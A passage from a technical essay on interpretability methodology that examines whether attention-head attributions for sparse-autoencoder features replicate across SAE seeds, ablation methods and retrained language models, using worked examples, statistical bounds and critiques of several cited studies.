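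| Sufficiency | F activates when H keeps its normal output and the other candidate heads get theirs from a control text | F stays off, or activates just as much when H's output comes from an unrelated text |
| Exclusivity | H alone accounts for nearly all of the concentration curve, which covers every layer that the claim covers | Another head has a comparable effect, or the curve jumps when a backup goes too |
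| Specificity | Removing H changes F far more than it changes other features that are equally active on the same texts | Many unrelated features change as much as F |

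## What agreement across SAE seeds shows about a head attribution

If a head passes these tests for a feature in one SAE, a natural next step is to retrain the SAE from another seed and see whether the same head ranks first. This check is useful but narrow, because the language model, the prompts and the ablation method all stay the same.

### What a new SAE seed can test

Ablating a head changes the residual stream from $x$ to $\tilde{x}$, and this happens in the language model, before any SAE reads the result. If $w_s$ is the feature's encoder direction in the SAE from seed $s$, its pre-activation changes by

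$$\Delta f_s^{\text{pre}} = w_s^{\top}(\tilde{x} - x)$$

Only $w_s$ differs between seeds, so the three SAEs measure the same change in the model along three directions. If the attributed head differs between seeds, the attribution depends on the dictionary of features each SAE learned.

However, the bias in an ablation method can repeat in every seed. The imagined constant head from earlier adds 5.7 to a feature on every text, so it can't explain why the feature responds to repetition, but zero ablation makes it look as if it does. If two more SAEs learn nearly the same direction, zeroing the head will lower their features by about 57% too, and the misleading attribution will look well replicated.

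A new SAE seed also can't show that another training run of the language model would use the same head. Each source of variation needs its own replication:

| What could have been different | Replication that tests it |
|---|---|
| The SAE's starting weights | Retrain the SAE with a new seed and change nothing else |
| The SAE's training text or its order | Retrain on other text, or on the same text in a new order |
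| The SAE's design (activation function, number of features, sparsity) | Train a different kind of SAE at the same place in the model |
| The test prompts | Repeat the ablation on fresh prompts with another format |
| The replacement value in the ablation | Repeat with a mean over control texts or a counterfactual |
| The reaction of later components | Repeat with those components frozen |
| The heads that serve as random controls | Draw many control sets |
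| The language model's training run | Retrain the language model from a new seed |

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* compared induction heads in Pythia 1B with random control heads from the same layers. Removing one random set raised accuracy on the induction test from 4.05% to 36.05%, while removing eight other random sets gave accuracies from 0.65% to 28.30%. A researcher who tested only one set could have concluded that removing random heads raises accuracy or that it lowers it, depending on the set.

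### The three seeds in the Gemma-2-2B experiment

The LessWrong author trained the main SAE with seed 42 and two more with seeds 43 and 44. The feature numbers differed, but in each SAE the five features that responded most strongly to the induction probes included one automatically described as detecting the second occurrence of a recent token. Removing the top 50 induction features lowered accuracy by 10.1, 18.8 and 12.2 percentage points, respectively.

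The concept therefore recurred, and removing the top features caused clear damage every time. The size of the damage is much less certain. The largest drop is almost twice the smallest, and a 95% confidence interval for the average, calculated from these three values, runs from about 2 to 25 points.

None of these results concerns heads. The author reports that the qualitative finding replicated in all three SAEs, but gives head-by-head numbers for only one. Zeroing head 3 may have had the largest effect in every SAE, which would suggest that the effect comes from something in head 3's output, such as a large constant part. Or a different head may have had the largest effect in each SAE, and only the disagreement between zero and mean ablation recurred. The three features would then depend on different heads despite their shared description.

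The SAE's model card points to the code repository for the head ablations. The card covers only one SAE, so anyone repeating the ablations with the other two might have to retrain them first. That is feasible, since the main SAE took 4.5 hours to train on a consumer GPU. According to the model card, TopK training with a different software library stalled on this task, so the result depends on more of the training setup than just the seed.

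A shared description is also weaker evidence than a shared direction. The automatic description of feature 15289 was based on 20 snippets of text, and one SAE could easily contain several features that fit that description. One might respond to repeated names and another to repeated sentence openings, with a different head causing each.

The author also scored the features of Google's published SAE for the same layer. Its 20 best induction features averaged 0.78, compared with 0.79 for the author's SAE. The two SAEs differ in architecture as well as seed. Neuronpedia's entry for Google's SAE, *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, lists it as a JumpReLU model, while the author's uses TopK. The similar scores suggest that both kinds of SAE find features that respond to repetition about equally strongly, but they don't indicate which heads those features depend on.

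### The same plane, different heads

Two features can count as a match even if different heads produce them. The following hypothetical example shows how.

Suppose head A writes only along a direction $u_1$ in the residual stream and head B writes only along $u_2$. Both directions have length 1, and they are perpendicular. One SAE learns $u_1$ and $u_2$ as its features. Another learns their normalised sum and difference:

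$$s = \frac{u_1 + u_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad d = \frac{u_1 - u_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

To keep things simple, each feature has the same encoder and decoder direction, and there are no biases. On a token where both heads write 4, the contributions are:

| Feature | From head A | From head B | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_1$ (first SAE) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| $u_2$ (first SAE) | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| $s$ (second SAE) | 2.83 | 2.83 | 5.66 |
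| $d$ (second SAE) | 2.83 | −2.83 | 0 |

Both SAEs span the same plane and reconstruct this token perfectly. The cosine similarity between $u_1$ and $s$ is 0.707, just above the usual threshold of 0.7, so a researcher could count them as the same feature. The feature's attribution would then change from 100/0 to 50/50, although the language model is unchanged.

Requiring a one-to-one pairing doesn't solve the problem. $u_1$ is as close to $d$ as it is to $s$, while $u_2$ points away from $d$. The pairing with the highest total similarity therefore matches $u_1$ with $d$ and $u_2$ with $s$. Both pairs pass the threshold, so every feature counts as stable, even though $u_2$ comes entirely from head B and half of $s$ comes from head A.

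Training could plausibly end with either SAE. Suppose half of all tokens look like the one above, and on the other half only head A writes. The first SAE needs two active features on the first kind of token and one on the second, while the second SAE needs one on the first kind and two on the second. Both average 1.5, so a training method that scores only reconstruction and the number of active features would favor neither. Across both kinds of token, head A supplies only two-thirds of $s$ on average. The tie depends on the text, because the second SAE couldn't reconstruct tokens where only head B wrote. Those would require a negative activation of $d$.

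Rotations like this may well happen in real SAEs, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features in GPT-2 span much the same space from seed to seed. A classifier they trained to recognise unstable features by direction in one SAE did almost as well on another. It is an open question whether different heads cause the different axes.

A stricter threshold helps less than one might expect. A feature with cosine $c$ to the original direction consists of $c$ times that direction plus $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ times a perpendicular one. If head B writes along the perpendicular direction as strongly as head A writes along the original, head A's share of the new feature is

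$$\frac{c}{c + \sqrt{1-c^2}}$$

| Cosine similarity | Head A's share, originally 100% |
|---|---|
| 0.707 | 50% |
| 0.90 | 67% |
| 0.95 | 75% |
| 0.99 | 88% |

Few matched pairs will have different heads for this reason, since another head has to write strongly in just the wrong direction. But even a very close match in direction doesn't guarantee that the heads match, so researchers have to compare the heads themselves.

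### Comparing all the heads

A researcher should choose the prompts, attribution method and candidate heads before training the extra SAEs. After training, they should match features by both encoder and decoder direction and check that matched features are active on the same tokens. They should then compute every candidate head's contribution to each matched feature, using the same tokens for all SAEs. For an SAE after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, direct attribution gives 104 contributions per feature, or 117 with the MLP blocks.

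Comparing only the top heads can mislead in both directions. A better method is to divide each head's contribution by the sum of all the absolute contributions, keeping its sign. If $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the results for head $k$ in two SAEs, the distance between the attributions is

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |a_k - b_k|$$

It is 0 if the two attributions are identical and 1 if they have no heads in common. Suppose three SAEs give these results for a matched feature:

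| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Same top head as the first SAE? | Distance from the first SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First SAE | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.22 | | |
| Second SAE | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.22 | No | 0.02 |
| Third SAE | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 | Yes | 0.55 |

The second SAE replicates the first almost perfectly, although a different head ranks first. The third has the same top head as the first but supports a very different claim, because it is the only one in which a single head dominates.

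These distances need a baseline, because a head with a large output may contribute heavily to almost every feature. The researcher can compute $D$ for random pairs of unmatched features. If matched pairs are no closer than random pairs, the agreement reflects the layer as a whole and has little to do with the feature.

It's also important to report the features that had no match. Suppose a researcher studies 100 features, finds a match for 40, and gets the same main head for 38 of those. Reporting only the matched features gives a replication rate of 95%, but leaves out the 60 attributions that remain untested. The unmatched features are the ones most likely to depend on the particular SAE, so omitting them biases the result towards replication.

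When a group of unmatched features spans the same space in both SAEs, a researcher can still compare the heads by their output within that space. Let $P$ be the projection onto the space and $h_k$ the output of head $k$. The length $\lVert P h_k \rVert$ doesn't depend on which directions an SAE uses to span it. In the invented example, the length is 4 for each head in both SAEs. It shows which heads write to that part of the residual stream, but it can't support a claim about a single feature.

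### How much three matching seeds are worth

Suppose head 3 ranks as the main cause of a matched feature in all three SAEs. If each of the layer's eight heads were equally likely to rank first, the second and third SAEs would both match the first only one time in 64, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the agreement.

Three agreeing SAEs don show that a fourth would probably agree. If a new SAE identifies head 3 with probability $p$, three in a row do so with probability $p^3$. The smallest $p$ that makes this at least 5% is $0.05^{1/3}$, or about 0.37, so the one-sided 95% lower bound on the agreement rate is only 37%. Head 3 could therefore come first in fewer than half of all SAEs.

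This calculation assumes that the researcher named head 3 in advance. If the first SAE suggested it, only the other two test the claim, and the lower bound falls to 22%. The bound rises slowly as more SAEs agree:

| SAEs that test the named head and all agree | Lower bound on the agreement rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |

The 1-in-64 figure also assumes that each head is equally likely to be the top head. If head 3 is the top head for 60% of all features in the layer, and the other seven heads share the rest equally, three unrelated features would have the same top head about 22% of the time. The comparison with random pairs of features shows whether some heads are the top head more often than others.

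Three SAEs are more informative if the researcher tests many matched features of the same kind instead of one feature. The results aren't independent, because they come from the same few SAEs and the same language model, but they give a reasonable estimate of how often attributions agree for that kind of feature. If nearly all induction features in a layer keep their main head across three seeds, a new attribution for an induction feature deserves more trust than its own three results would justify.

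### Stable effects from unstable features

Instability would matter less if features from different SAEs still traced back to the same part of the network. *PHYSSAE* (Patil, R A and Honnavar, 2026) provides some evidence that they do, though in a very different kind of model. It studied physics-informed neural networks, small networks that learn to solve differential equations such as the heat equation. The study covered six equations, with three networks for each equation and three SAEs for each network.

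The SAEs agreed very little. Matched features had an average cosine similarity of 0.353, and only 1.5% of them exceeded 0.7. For comparison, a random direction in the layer's 128-dimensional space has a cosine similarity of about 0.27 with the closest of 512 other random directions.

For each physical concept, such as the steepness of the solution, Patil and colleagues removed the feature that correlated best with it. They measured what share of the grid of positions and times contained 80% of the resulting change. This share averaged 32%, against 59% when they removed components found by principal component analysis, a standard method without sparsity. They report that the share was stable across networks and conclude that localised effects are a property of the network, not of any particular SAE.

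The experiment gives only weak support for that conclusion. It compared networks trained from different seeds, with one SAE for each, so it didn't test whether another SAE on the same network would give the same result. Patil and colleagues report variation across networks below 0.05 for four of the six equations, but the spreads in their results table range from 0.11 to 0.33, though these may include differences between concepts. The output of these networks is a linear function of the layer studied, so removing a feature changes the output in proportion to the feature's activation. A localised effect therefore shows only that the feature is active in a small part of the grid.

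In this study, "location" also means a region of space and time, not a component of the network, and the measure describes how concentrated an effect is but not where it falls. The results make it more plausible that some property of a feature can be stable when the feature isn't. To show this for heads, a researcher would have to find features for the same concept in several SAEs and compare every head's contribution to them.

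### Retraining the language model

A claim about a head in Gemma-2-2B can be true even if other training runs of Gemma don't use the same head. Retraining the language model matters only for broader claims, for example that models of this kind generally use one head for repetition.

Head numbers aren't comparable between independently trained models, because swapping two heads in a layer, along with all their weights, leaves a model's output unchanged. Researchers have to compare heads by layer and behaviour instead.

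*Spectral Probe-Circuits* includes a test of six small transformers that differed only in their seed. Each had eight layers of 16 heads and was trained on children's stories mixed with a retrieval task, in which the model must recall a secret code word from earlier in the text. The study selected a few heads in each model by how much their outputs came to vary with the prompt during training, then ablated them by setting their outputs to zero. It gives detailed results for two of the models.

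In one of these models, the four chosen heads were all in layer 0. Removing them cut accuracy from 84% to 15%, but removing the strongest alone cut it only to 60%, so no single head accounted for the full drop. In the other, two of the chosen heads were in layer 6 and two were in layer 7, and removing all four cut accuracy from 53% to 27%. In the remaining four models, the chosen heads were in layers 5 to 7.

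The two models with detailed results clearly differ in how much they rely on layers 6 and 7. Removing all 32 heads in those layers lowered the first model's accuracy by less than 2 points at the same stage of training. But the models may also overlap. In the second model, removing the layer 0 heads with the same numbers as the first model's chosen heads did as much damage as removing the second model's own chosen heads. The study takes this to mean that both models use those layer 0 heads, but its random controls for the second model came from layers 6 and 7. Removing any four heads in layer 0 might have done similar damage.

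Continuing to train a model seems to change less than training a new one from scratch. The same study followed a 124-million-parameter model whose training switched from one collection of web text to another. The same five heads passed the study's test for induction attention before and after the switch.

Rai and Ganguly (2026) got a very different result in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, where they trained five small transformers to recognise jets, or sprays of particles, that come from top quarks. In each model, they zeroed each of 16 heads in turn and ranked the heads by how much the model's confidence fell. The same six heads ranked highest in all five models, though their order varied.

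This agreement is surprisingly exact. Two of the six heads are in layer 0, three are in layer 1 and one is in layer 3. Even if every model had to use that many heads in each layer, there would be 96 possible sets, and five unrelated models would all use the same one about once in 85 million times. Something other than the task must have distinguished the heads. The five runs may have shared their starting weights, which would make them less independent than runs with different seeds usually are.

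The two studies also selected heads differently, one by how the heads' outputs varied and the other by the effect of zeroing them. The jet models had 16 candidate heads, and the story models had 128. These differences make it hard to tell whether the jet task really has a more consistent solution.

The jet models also show that a stable measurement can be misleading. Zeroing head 1 of layer 0 lowered the confidence score by 1.49 on average, with a spread of only 0.05 across seeds. But zeroing heads 1 and 2 together lowered it by 0.73. Rai and Ganguly interpret this as redundancy, but removing two redundant heads should do more damage than removing one. More likely, the model relies on a balance between the two heads, and zeroing only one upsets it. If so, much of the 1.49 drop comes from the ablation itself, and it recurred in every model because the researchers used the same ablation each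 time.
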